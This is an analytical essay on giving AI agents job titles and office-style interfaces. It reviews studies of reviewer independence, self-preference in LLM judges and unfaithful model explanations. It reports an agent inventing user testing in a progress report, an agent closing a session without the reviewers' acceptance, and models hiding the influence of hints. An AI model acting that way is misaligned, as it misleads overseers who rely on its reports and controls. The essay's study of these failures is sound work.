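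The Critic has no function for listing the source documents, so it can't look at them, whereas a human reviewer who had promised not to look could break the promise. According to Waites's earlier draft, the database would also reject the request. This is the same kind of restriction as withholding the editing tool from the spreadsheet team's reviewer, and it would work just as well if the agents had numbers instead of names.

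Information may still get through the barrier, because the Critic has a function for listing feedback documents, including the Corroborator's reports on what the sources do and don't support.

The system ran 474 small projects on Claude 4.5 models, under continuous human supervision, and completed 69% of them. The Corroborator marked 381 of 733 documents (52%) as "fabricated", meaning that at least one claim lacked support. Tossing a coin would also produce a nearly even split, so the split alone does not support Waites's view that the checker was discriminating between good and bad drafts. The label also covers some true claims. The Corroborator rejected six consecutive drafts about the system itself, and some of the features they described were real but undocumented.

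In 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's mark rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first draft and the last. This rise is hard to interpret because the same agent gave both marks. The system also keeps revising a draft until the mark reaches 85, so any project that finishes normally must end with a high mark.

The most interesting result came from an impossible task, in which the Composer had to summarize a literature review from the raw transcript of a partly failed search, with only titles, authors and snippets. The Composer first invented themes and then asked for clarification, and the Corroborator rejected both attempts. On the third attempt it listed the papers, and the Critic scored the draft at 28. On the fourth it refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and the Critic scored that draft at 85.

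Waites credits the structure, because it blocked invention and gave an honest refusal a high mark. But the system was helping to write the paper at the time, so its agents had access to Waites's theory of how institutions encourage honesty. The Critic praised the refusal as "institutional design working correctly". The theory's vocabulary may therefore have produced some of the behaviour. Waites acknowledges this problem and mentions a similar case from before the agents had read the theory.

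None of the projects had a control condition. Giving the Critic the sources in half of a new set of projects would test the effect of the separation. At the reported average of $0.29 per completed project, 200 projects would cost about $58 in model use, though paying people to judge the documents would cost much more.

### A company with a human resources department

*From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) copies much more of a company's structure. In its system, OneManCompany, the chief executive is the only human. A human resources agent recruits other agents from an online market, and a chief operating officer agent divides each project into a tree of tasks. Every agent is an "employee" made up of a "talent" (its prompts, skills and tools) and a "container" (the software that runs it).

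The agents have job titles, but a task scheduler controls their work. A task can start only after a supervisor has accepted the results it depends on, and a parent task is complete only when all its subtasks are. If a task is still disputed after three rounds of review, the scheduler passes it to a higher supervisor. The scheduler also marks any task that runs for more than an hour as failed. Together with a spending limit, these rules keep a project from running forever, but they don't guarantee a correct result, because the supervisor that accepts it is usually another language model.

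The researchers tested the system on PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects that each start from a written list of requirements. OneManCompany scored 84.67%, and the best earlier system scored 69.19%. (They define the score as the share of tasks completed, but 84.67% of 50 isn't a whole number, so it probably includes partial credit.)

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the company structure, because the earlier scores come from the benchmark's published results. The best-scoring earlier system used Claude 4.5, whereas OneManCompany used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside the coding agent Claude Code, together with a small Gemini model. One of its agents also had a plugin that added skills. Running the same version of Claude Code alone, with the same plugin, would have shown how much of the 15-point gain came from the company structure. OneManCompany cost about $6.91 per project,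 and the benchmark gives no costs for the earlier systems.

The human resources procedures are the most literal part of the metaphor. The system reviews each employee after every three projects. Three failed reviews in a row lead to a "Performance Improvement Plan", and one more failure leads to dismissal. Yu, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured what these procedures contribute. Dismissing an agent means that the harness stops using its set of prompts, tools and notes. Replacing a poor set could well help, but a replacement that runs on the same model will have the same underlying tendencies.

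One of the paper's case studies shows a simpler way to improve an agent. A human tester found that a fighting game displayed its characters incorrectly because the art agent's pictures weren't divided properly into separate frames. The system gave the art agent a new skill for dividing them, and the game then worked. A single agent could also have used the tester's feedback and the new skill.

### Gas Town and its successor

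Developers have also tried such hierarchies on their own work, without controlled comparisons. In January 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge released Gas Town, which coordinates dozens of coding agents. In *Welcome to Gas Town*, Yegge (2026) presents it as a solution to the tedium of running many copies of Claude Code, where work gets lost and it's hard to track which copy is doing what.

Appleton's *Gas Town's Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale* describes the system's roles, based on only light use of it. The user talks to the Mayor, which splits up the work but never writes code. Temporary workers called Polecats each complete one task and then disappear. The Witness checks on the Polecats, and the Refinery merges their changes into the main code.

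Appleton sees practical reasons for giving each agent one job. The developer can write a more precise prompt, limit what the agent can access and run many agents at once. Gas Town also saves each agent's identity and current task in a file outside the model, so a new session can take over when the previous one's context fills up. Most of these benefits come from permissions, queues and saved files, and would remain if the Mayor were called "dispatcher".

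The hierarchy also creates extra work. Models trained as helpful assistants tend to wait for instructions, so Gas Town's supervisors spend much of their time sending messages to workers that have stalled. Giving an agent a supervisor's role also doesn't make it reliable. One user quoted by Appleton complained that "the witness regularly forgets to look at stuff". Appleton estimates that Yegge was spending $2,000 to $5,000 a month, and attributes some of this cost to lost work and bugs that agents fixed more than once.

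In *The Future of Coding Agents* (2026), Yegge predicted that Gas Town's instability would fade during the year as models became smarter, even if he did nothing to improve it. *Welcome to Gas City* (Yegge, 2026) reports that by May he had moved all his own work to a successor. In August he wrote that Gas Town had worked "brilliantly" up to Claude Opus 4.6 but "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the newer model kept trying to do "just two more things" to Gas Town itself and never got to the real work.

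Yegge adds that Gas Town had other problems, and that he had used it only to build itself. His account is one developer's recollection, with no single agent doing the same work for comparison. Opus 4.7 might have fiddled just as much on its own. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a better model doesn't always improve an organisation built around an older one. If the supervisors were also running Opus 4.7, they probably had the same habit of fiddling as the workers they were meant to keep on task.

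### A chief executive for a shop

In Project Vend, a Claude agent called Claudius runs a small, real shop in Anthropic's offices. The first phase lost money, partly because Claudius gave too many discounts. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic added a manager, a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. But Seymour approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits went up. Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite its chief executive.

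In the same period, Claudius also got a newer model, better tools for research and for tracking costs, and a procedure that required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considered procedures among the most useful changes. That fits the experiments comparing procedures with job titles, but because the changes overlapped, the shop's accounts can't show how much each one contributed.

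The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents as his fellow executives and staff, and described it in the *Wired* article *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* (2025). The agent acting as chief technology officer phoned him with a progress report that included user testing that had never happened. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, the agents kept planning it until they had used up the credits that paid for their messages. At other times they did nothing unless prompted. Limiting each agent's turns made meetings more useful.

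The title of chief technology officer may have contributed to the invented user testing, since reporting progress is part of that job. But an agent with no title might also invent progress if someone asked for a report and its context contained no record of the work. Developers should check for the failure Ratliff describes. To find out whether the title causes it, they would need to compare the agent with a no-role baseline and check each report against a log of what the agent had done.

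## Interfaces that present agents as colleagues

In the spreadsheet team, the interface shows a name and portrait beside the reviewer's comments for the developer, who reads the comments and decides whether to release the code. This skeuomorphic interface, which imitates an office, can influence the developer's decision even if the model never receives the name or portrait.

### Names, inboxes and company charts

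Some companies give an agent only a friendly name, while others give it many of the records an employee would have. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title, a job description, monthly performance reviews and a place on the team's org chart. Staff write to it through a shared inbox or chat thread. It matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts memos for approval, but it can't release a payment until a human manager signs off.

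Real companies have gone about as far. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) says that the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human ones. Lattice withdrew some of their "rights" after a backlash. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass) reports that Evan Ratliff gave the AI co-founders at HurumoAI their own email addresses.

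When Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker. According to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, most of whom work at the consultancy BCG, leaders hope that presenting AI this way will make it feel less foreign to staff, or show investors and customers that the company is ambitious about AI.

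### What the office analogy teaches and hides

Designers were already debating such analogies in the early 1980s. In *Metaphor and the Cognitive Representation of Computing Systems*, Carroll and Thomas (1982) argued that people learn new things by metaphorically extending what they already know, so an interface that suggests a poor metaphor is harder to learn. In *Metaphor in UX Design*, Nielsen uses the computer "desktop" as an example of a helpful metaphor. Its familiar terms help users understand an abstract system, so someone who knows how an office works can guess what a folder is for.

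In *Analogy considered harmful*, Halasz and Moran (1982) objected to the common advice to introduce computers by analogy. Their opening examples include a filing cabinet and a personal servant, and the servant is close to how companies now present agents. The filing cabinet analogy suggests that each document is in one drawer and that users find it by looking through the drawers. It does not suggest that a computer can search every document at once, so a user who reasons only from the analogy may spend hours filing documents carefully.

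A guide from Syntagm recommends comparing the relationships in the familiar setting with those in the new one. Some of what happens between a manager and an employee carries over to an agent, since the manager still describes a task, sets limits and gets work back. Memory and accountability don't carry over in the same way. An employee who is corrected on Monday will probably remember the correction on Tuesday, but an agent will have it only if the harness saves it and puts it back into the context. An employee can also lose pay or a job over a serious mistake, which an agent can't. People who see an inbox with the agent's name on it learn how to send it work, but they may also assume that it has an employee's memory and accountability.

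### The same documents from a tool, an agent or a person

Wiles and colleagues tested whether the word "employee" changes how carefully people check work. In January 2026 they invited the surveyed managers back for a 20-minute review of five documents with planted errors. Finance managers checked budget documents and human resources managers checked job descriptions. Of the 857 who took part, 813 passed an attention check.

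Managers in the same field all got the same drafts, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three introductions. The first group read that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. The second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third group read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

The main score was F1, as in the tests of job titles on datasets. Here it falls when a manager misses planted errors or flags things that aren't errors.

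The researchers also asked whether managers wanted someone else to review the documents. Almost all did when asking carried no penalty, so a second version of the question tied the choice to reward tickets. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leaders and the AI system.

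Across the whole sample, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. F1 fell by 0.3 points out of 100, with a standard error of 1.9, so an average fall of much more than 4 points is unlikely. The results changed when the researchers separated managers by whether their companies already listed AI agents on a chart. Each cell in the table gives the AI tool group's result, then the estimated change in points under the AI employee label.

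| Measure | All managers | No agents on the chart | Agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, out of 100 | 48, −0.4 | 49, +1.5 | 44, −6.9 |
| Planted errors caught | 41%, −0.4 | 42%, +1.5 | 37%, −7.1 |
| Asked for further review, with stakes | 46%, +2.6 | 45%, −3.1 | 50%, +22.1 |
| Responsibility given to self | 59%, −1.7 | 62%, +0.5 | 51%, −9.3 |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14%, +3.2 | 12%, +1.7 | 19%, +8.4 |

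(The first column differs slightly from the figure of 0.3 because Wiles and colleagues estimated the average in two ways.)

At companies with agents on the org chart, the AI employee label lowered F1 by 16% compared with the tool group and raised requests for further review by 44%. The human employee label didn't lower F1 at these companies. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the word "employee" has little effect until a company makes it credible by giving agents a formal place. Krass reports that one manager told the researchers about an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong at that manager's company, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, because people feel that the system is responsible while only humans can face the consequences.

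### How strong the subgroup result is

The researchers randomised the label, but not whether a manager's company charts its agents. The comparison within companies that chart their agents is therefore a fair experiment, but it can't show that the chart made those managers respond differently. These companies are larger (31% have more than 10,000 staff, against 17% of the others), and their managers are less senior and use AI more often. Wiles and colleagues looked for the same pattern by company size, daily AI use and employment in the technology industry, and didn't find it. But they tested these explanations one at a time, and something they didn't measure could still be responsible.

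The subgroup is also small: if 23% of the 813 managers worked at such companies, only about 60 of them were assigned to each label. The label's effect on F1 differed between the two kinds of company by 8.4 points, with a standard error of 3.9 ($p \approx 0.03$). For requests for review, the difference was 25 points ($p \approx 0.004$). The evidence for differences in how managers assigned responsibility was weaker ($p \approx 0.06$ and $p \approx 0.07$).

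A $p$ of 0.03 is convincing if the researchers planned this one comparison, but much less so if they tried several subgroups and picked the best. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the study's public registration, lists five kinds of outcome and doesn't mention company charts. The full analysis plan is private, so outsiders can't check whether it included the subgroup. In the researchers' favour, they asked about charts in the first survey, before anyone saw a label, and they have a reason to expect the effect in that subgroup. The result for requests would stay significant after a strict correction for about a dozen comparisons, but the result for F1 wouldn't stay significant after a correction for two.

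The introductions also differed in more than the label. The tool group read that they had used the tool themselves and had only recently started doing so. The AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had written the drafts, had been on the team for six months and appeared on the department's chart. It makes sense to check a new tool more closely than an established colleague, and to feel more responsible for a draft you produced yourself. A fairer comparison would describe an AI tool that had drafted the documents on its own and had been in use in the department for six months. F1 did not fall with the human Alex, who also had six months on the team and a place on the chart, so those details alone probably don't make people careless, though they may matter more for a machine.

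The rise in requests for review isn't clearly a fault either, although Kropp, one of the researchers, described it to Rogelberg as "passing the buck". Managers in these companies caught only 37% of the errors even when they thought a tool had written the drafts, so most of them were right to ask for help under the rules of the experiment. Based on the researchers' regression, the AI employee label raised the share who made the right decision about asking from about 51% to 68%. Part of that increase comes from the worse checking itself, since managers who catch fewer errors are more often right to ask for help. The label still seems to have made managers better at judging when someone else should check, while making their own checking worse.

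### Why the press reports 18%

Most press accounts give a different figure and leave out the subgroup. According to BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues) reported that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. The summary presents this as a result for a study of more than 1,200 managers. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) repeated the 18% figure, along with the 44%, as a finding about people in general. The experiment found no sign that the label made the average manager less careful, but a reader of these accounts would think it did.

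The March 2026 draft of the study doesn't contain the 18% figure. That figure probably comes from the share of planted errors that managers caught, whereas the 16% comes from F1. A fall of 7.1 points from 37% is a 19% reduction, but the regression implies a starting point of 39.3%, which makes it 18%. If so, both percentages describe the same small group of managers, and "18% fewer errors" describes the change in their checking more plainly.

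The higher figure doesn't seem to be a later correction. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July 2026 version, newly subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", and still gives 16% for the 23% of managers whose companies list agents on their org charts.

Rogelberg also reports that managers in the AI employee group were 7% more worried about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their companies would use it. In the March draft, the randomised label lowered the share who worried about their jobs by only 0.7 points. The link with lower trust comes from a correlation in the first survey between trust and how leaders talk about AI. Companies that call AI a teammate may differ in many other ways that make staff uneasy.

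### The chat window

An agent with no name or portrait can still seem like a person if users reach it through a chat window. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) points out that chat interfaces copy messaging apps, with turn-taking, text that arrives as if someone were speaking, and blinking dots that make computation look like reflection. ChatGPT greeted users in January 2026 with "Where should we begin?" Claude's interface displayed a warning, in the smallest type on the screen, that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes.

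So and colleagues accept that the resemblance makes these systems easy to use, but they object that it hides the differences, including the training data, human labour and energy behind each answer. They also call the pauses for "thinking" artificial, but a model that reasons before it answers does need the time. They want interfaces to show whether a system is generating, revising or reasoning, and where the user's judgement is needed.

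Some of their alternatives make the machine more visible, for example by presenting a model as a fire or generator and showing how much energy it uses. TalkTuner, an existing interface, shows users the profile that a model has formed of them. Other alternatives exaggerate the human resemblance until it becomes uncomfortable, such as an imagined AI employee that claps loudly after everything the user types, which is meant to make people notice how hollow a chatbot's praise is.

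So and colleagues call their paper a design provocation and tested none of its ideas on users. They cite research in which added friction, such as showing several answers instead of one, reduced overreliance on AI. That doesn't mean all friction will help. An energy meter may make a finance manager think about the climate, but it won't help them find a wrong total in a budget. To help with that, the interface would have to show which figures the agent read and which calculations it ran.

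### Asking a designer, an engineer and a researcher

Familiar roles may be more useful when someone wants several opinions. In *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a chat tool in which GPT-4 played a Designer, an Engineer and a Machine Learning Researcher, and a fourth agent called Sage summed up. A picture of the current speaker appeared beside the conversation. Eighteen employees of a large technology company each used the tool in mid-2024 to discuss a problem from their own work.

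Several participants liked having more than one voice. One, in an advisory job, said that with an ordinary chatbot she had to take on the different personas herself and sometimes didn't know which ones she needed. She could tell from the agents' role names what kinds of question she could ask. But nearly every participant spent more than half the conversation with a single agent, and one felt "stuck with a designer". Another worried that hearing from three agents could make a plan seem complete when it had left out an indirect stakeholder.

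Participants trusted the agents most when the answers matched solutions they were already considering. When an idea was new to them, they wanted sources or an explanation. They valued human colleagues partly for challenging them, and wanted the tool to challenge them too. One participant said that when the agents consulted and supported each other like people, she felt nudged to take their word without checking.

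The agents seldom disagreed, partly because Adavi and colleagues had instructed them to build on one another's answers in the spirit of "yes, and". All three also ran on the same model, so they were likely to share its mistakes. The study didn't compare the tool with a single chatbot that listed design, engineering and statistical questions under plain headings. Such a list might have prompted the same useful questions without making agreement look like independent confirmation.

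### From agents to skills at Atlassian

The workplace software company Atlassian moved away from personified agents. Rapid launches of its AI tool, Rovo, had left users with dozens of role-based agents that looked and behaved inconsistently. Even inside the company, "agent" could mean a personified assistant, a set of automated capabilities or any feature that used AI.

At Atlassian, a team led by the designer Rachel Shepard broke the agents up into "skills", smaller capabilities named after tasks. Users can choose a skill from a menu, type a slash command, or describe what they want in a chat and let the software pick the skill. Users no longer have to work out which of several dozen characters handles their request. Atlassian also concluded that what users see doesn't have to mirror how the code is organised. A company can therefore keep separate prompts and permissions without presenting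 each one to users as a character.

Atlassian says that people used the features more after the change, but gives no figures. It also built a shared registry of skills, new developer tools and new quality tests, any of which could have contributed. More use also doesn't mean better supervision. Shepard's team asked whether the features even needed the label "AI", because "It's just stuff that works." That approach may suit a button that shortens a paragraph. For a budget report, hiding the AI could make people check less, and So and colleagues recommend the opposite. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues can't resolve this, because all its introductions named a source for the drafts.

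### The case for familiar roles

People already know how to delegate to other people, and a familiar role lets them use that knowledge with agents. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, helps leaders divide work between humans and machines. Fuller also expects this to make agents easier to understand and to improve adoption. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) offers some support from management theory. It compares handing a whole task to AI with management by delegation, in which a manager sets goals and constraints and leaves the steps to the employee. The manager must know that the employee is competent and give feedback on the results, so a job title alone isn't enough for this method to work.

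The experiment on charts provides some evidence for the claim about familiarity, since a brief exercise with ALEX-3 evidently made the idea of managing an AI employee less strange. In the tool group, 58% of managers said they would be comfortable doing so. The AI employee label raised that share by 11 points, a clearly significant effect that appeared across the whole sample.

There was no matching increase in willingness to adopt AI, but about 89% of the tool group already wanted to adopt it, which left little room for an increase. The label might have a larger effect on sceptical staff. Comfort is also not clearly a benefit when the job is to catch errors. None of the managers delegated a task to an agent in the experiment, so it couldn't test whether a familiar role leads to clearer instructions or better choices about what to delegate.

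Most of what Fuller recommends would work without the personification. A company can write down an agent's tasks, limits and performance standards under the name "invoice matching". Kropp told Rogelberg that the researchers aren't telling companies to keep AI off their charts or to stop naming it, only to manage the effect on staff. Wiles and colleagues advise pairing each agent with a person who answers for its work. That seems sensible, but their experiment didn't test whether giving ALEX-3 a named human owner would restore the lost attention.

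The spreadsheet team could try this with little effort. It could replace the portrait with a note that an automated check compared the new code with the specification, and that the check read the changed files but ran no tests. The note would also name the developer responsible for the release. The company could then plant the same bugs in code shown with each version of the screen and count how many its developers catch.

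## What role names lead designers to assume about the system

Programmers who name part of a program after an ability they hope it has can fool themselves into believing it has that ability. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) calls such names "wishful mnemonics". One example is a main loop named UNDERSTAND. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

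Mitchell (2021) argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that such names can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even when engineers use them as shorthand and know they aren't literal.

If the spreadsheet team followed McDermott's advice, the log entry "the reviewer approved the engineer's code" would become something like "call 47, given the output of calls 2 to 46, returned 'approve'". A developer reading the second version is more likely to ask whether call 47 ran the code.

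Unlike the name of a loop in a 1976 program, a role label can change a language model's output, because the model processes the label as part of its context. A developer who only wants to think more clearly about the system can rename the reviewer in logs and diagrams and leave the prompt unchanged.

### Whether the reviewer is independent

In a company, a second person reading the specification will often notice what the first person misread. Suppose the engineer agent misreads "past orders" as excluding cancelled ones. The reviewer agent runs on the same model, so it may well read the phrase the same way and approve the code.

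Even different models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random errors would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, weaker models got higher marks than they deserved, because the key contained some of the same wrong answers.

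*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports the closest test to the spreadsheet team's case. Ten models each judged 2,180 finished pieces of code without knowing which model had written them. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece had a correct counterpart by the same model. On average the reviewers were right 53% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The word "meticulous" might make a lenient model stricter without making it better at telling correct code from wrong code.

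The wrong code in this test was hard to spot because the agents that wrote it had already reported it as finished. But a reviewer in a real team also receives code that its writers have reported as finished.

Reviewers can also depend on the code's author for evidence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that review agents rarely run the code they review (8%). In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

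### Self-preference

A model may also prefer its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

$$D = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}.$$

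$D$ is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If an answer gets an average of fifth place from the other judges and third from its own model, $D = 2$. All the judges assess the same text, so writing better answers doesn't in itself raise a model's $D$. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The prompt had called every judge "an expert US physician", but that title didn't make them impartial.

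$D$ can be positive even if a model doesn't recognise its own work. A model that gives extra weight to side effects will mention them in its own answers and favour other answers that do so. The practical problem for code review is much the same either way, since a reviewer that shares the author's idea of good code will tend to miss what the author missed.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty. A model that got a question wrong is often unsure when it judges the answers, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. The paper therefore compares how strongly a judge favours its own wrong answer with how strongly it favours another model's wrong answer to the same question. With this comparison, about half of the earlier results it rechecked lost statistical significance.

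The correction removed less of the bias in larger models. On one set of general requests, the remaining self-preference was close to zero in the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, but 4.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 in the 14-billion model and 11.9 in the 32-billion model. These results come from only one model family on one test, and all of these models are small by current standards.

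Labels can also bias a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged material with no recognisable writing style, and self-preference disappeared. But the judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had produced it. Telling a reviewer that "the engineer" wrote the code may have the same effect as labelling it someone else's work. If so, the role name would make the review harsher but no more accurate.

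### What a second review can add

A model's review of its own work can still help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 improved its programs by reviewing its drafts, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained little, perhaps because it had already caught most of what a reviewer could find.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by the same model in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The scoring may also have been unfair to the same-model reviews, because Song's program matched keywords against error descriptions in Korean, and 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main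 run were in English.

The spreadsheet team's reviewer is independent only in that its context leaves out the author's conversation. In Song's data, removing that conversation raised F1 by only 1.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers that run on different models can also agree on a mistake. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes a climate science system in which two reviewers sometimes made the same false criticism, and the working agent then changed correct code in response.

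Information from outside the models is more reliable. In the main experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, agents worked through 280 chains of 20 programming requests, and hidden tests checked the code after each request. On their own, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. When the researchers told them only that verification had failed and let them retry each failed request once, they completed 59%. The reviewer in the spreadsheet team would probably become more independent if the harness ran tests that the engineer hadn't written and gave the reviewer the results.

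### Limits in the prompt and limits in the code

A developer may assume that an agent called "reviewer" will only review. The sentence "never change the files yourself" makes editing less likely, but it works like any other text in the context. Suppose the reviewer obeys it in 99.9% of calls (an invented figure). If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 calls is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

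A reviewer without an editing tool can't make that mistake, however many calls it handles.

In *CMIP-Forge*, reviewers could send work back with the verdict "revise", and a session was supposed to end when they accepted the work. But in four of the system's studies, the working agent acknowledged a request to change its code, never formally resubmitted the code, and closed the session itself. A few lines in the harness could have enforced this rule by keeping the session open until the reviewers' calls returned "accept".

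*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EntCollabBench, a test from May 2026 that sets limits on agents in both the prompts and the software. In the test, 11 agents staff six departments of a simulated company. Eight do operational work and are prompted to pass on anything outside their responsibilities. The other three approve or reject requests and are prompted to answer "out of scope" when no rule in their field applies. The software shows each agent only the tools for its job, and the company's servers reject any call that lacks the right identity token. Yu and colleagues didn't test the prompts without the tokens, so their results can't show how often the agents would have overstepped.

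Enforced permissions have limits too. Agents in the test sometimes attempted another specialist's step instead of handing it over. A server can reject a call the agent isn't permitted to make, but it can't ensure that the agent writes a good message to the specialist.

Limits written in the prompt can also be useful, because many important rules are hard to express in code. A server can check which agent is asking for a refund, but not whether the refund is fair. A prompt is a reasonable place for such rules when someone can catch and reverse a mistake. But when an agent can delete data or pay money, the developer should put as much of the limit as possible into the code.

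### A failing role or a bad handoff

A manager may conclude that a team member who keeps failing is bad at the job. In EntCollabBench, the member that kept failing was the knowledge-base specialist, which maintains help articles for several departments. Even with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model overall, it did its part correctly in only 66% of cases in the single-stage tasks, the lowest rate among the eight operational roles.

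But the specialist's pass rate depended heavily on which agent received the original request. The table combines the results for all models.

| Agent that started the task | Specialist passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge-base specialist itself | 163 of 253 | 64.4% |
| IT change engineer | 78 of 143 | 54.5% |
| Collaboration specialist | 37 of 76 | 48.7% |
| Customer support specialist | 114 of 241 | 47.3% |
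| IT service desk | 98 of 209 | 46.9% |
| Human resources specialist | 64 of 186 | 34.4% |

Overall, the specialist passed 45.7% of the time when another agent started the task, almost 19 percentage points less than when it started the task itself. Yu and colleagues found that earlier agents often left out the handoff, passed on incomplete instructions or referred to the wrong record. The scoring adds to the gap because an agent fails if its expected actions are missing from the record, even when no other agent contacted it.

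The starting agent depends on the kind of task, so the comparison isn't a fair experiment. Requests that begin in human resources may involve harder articles. To separate the two explanations, a developer could take the failed cases, write a correct handoff by hand and rerun only the specialist's step. If the specialist then succeeds, rewriting its role description is unlikely to help much.

Cuadron and Gupta ran something close to this experiment with programming agents. They gave agents the same requests on two versions of a project, one containing an agent's undetected mistake and one with the original developers' working code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often on the working code. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, but on only 61.1% when three or more were. (Part of that larger gap comes from the requests themselves,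 since difficult ones tend to cluster.)

The same problem explains how a team of competent agents can perform badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agents passed their individual parts of the single-stage tasks about 88% of the time on average, but the model completed only 62% of all tasks, because each task required every agent involved to pass. If agents each pass 88% of the time, independently, then three agents all pass in $0.88^3 \approx 68\%$ of tasks, and four in about 60%.

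In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read records of failed runs from several popular frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, in three groups: faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the result. Only one type is an agent disobeying its role. The types describe failures visible in the records, which aren't always the underlying causes, but they give a developer places to look before blaming the specialist agent.

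Sometimes the role does have a weakness of its own. The knowledge-base specialist, whose work involves fiddly updates across several databases, failed more than a third of the time even when it started the task. GPT-5.4's collaboration specialist passed 84% of its parts in single-stage tasks but only 35% in multi-stage ones. It often comes last in the chain, but it also made errors of its own, such as giving an email address where the tool needed an account key. Designers can address that error with a clearer tool description or an example of a correct call, which a more senior title would not provide.

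### Reasons given in character

Suppose the reviewer rejects a change and writes, "In my experience, code like this brings down checkout pages." The model has no such experience. It may have written the comment because its prompt mentions last week's broken checkout page, and it may have rejected the code for some other reason.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. That would be a plausible explanation from a person, but it didn't describe the model's own calculation.

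Models that reason at length before answering can also fail to mention what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

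These models are now old, and the experiments tested hints rather than job titles. But measurements of a model's activations show that a role description also changes its internal state, and there is no more reason to expect the model to report that influence than to report a hint. Asking the reviewer why it rejected the code will only produce more text in character, so a developer can instead test whether the checkout story caused the rejection by deleting the story and rerunning the review many times.

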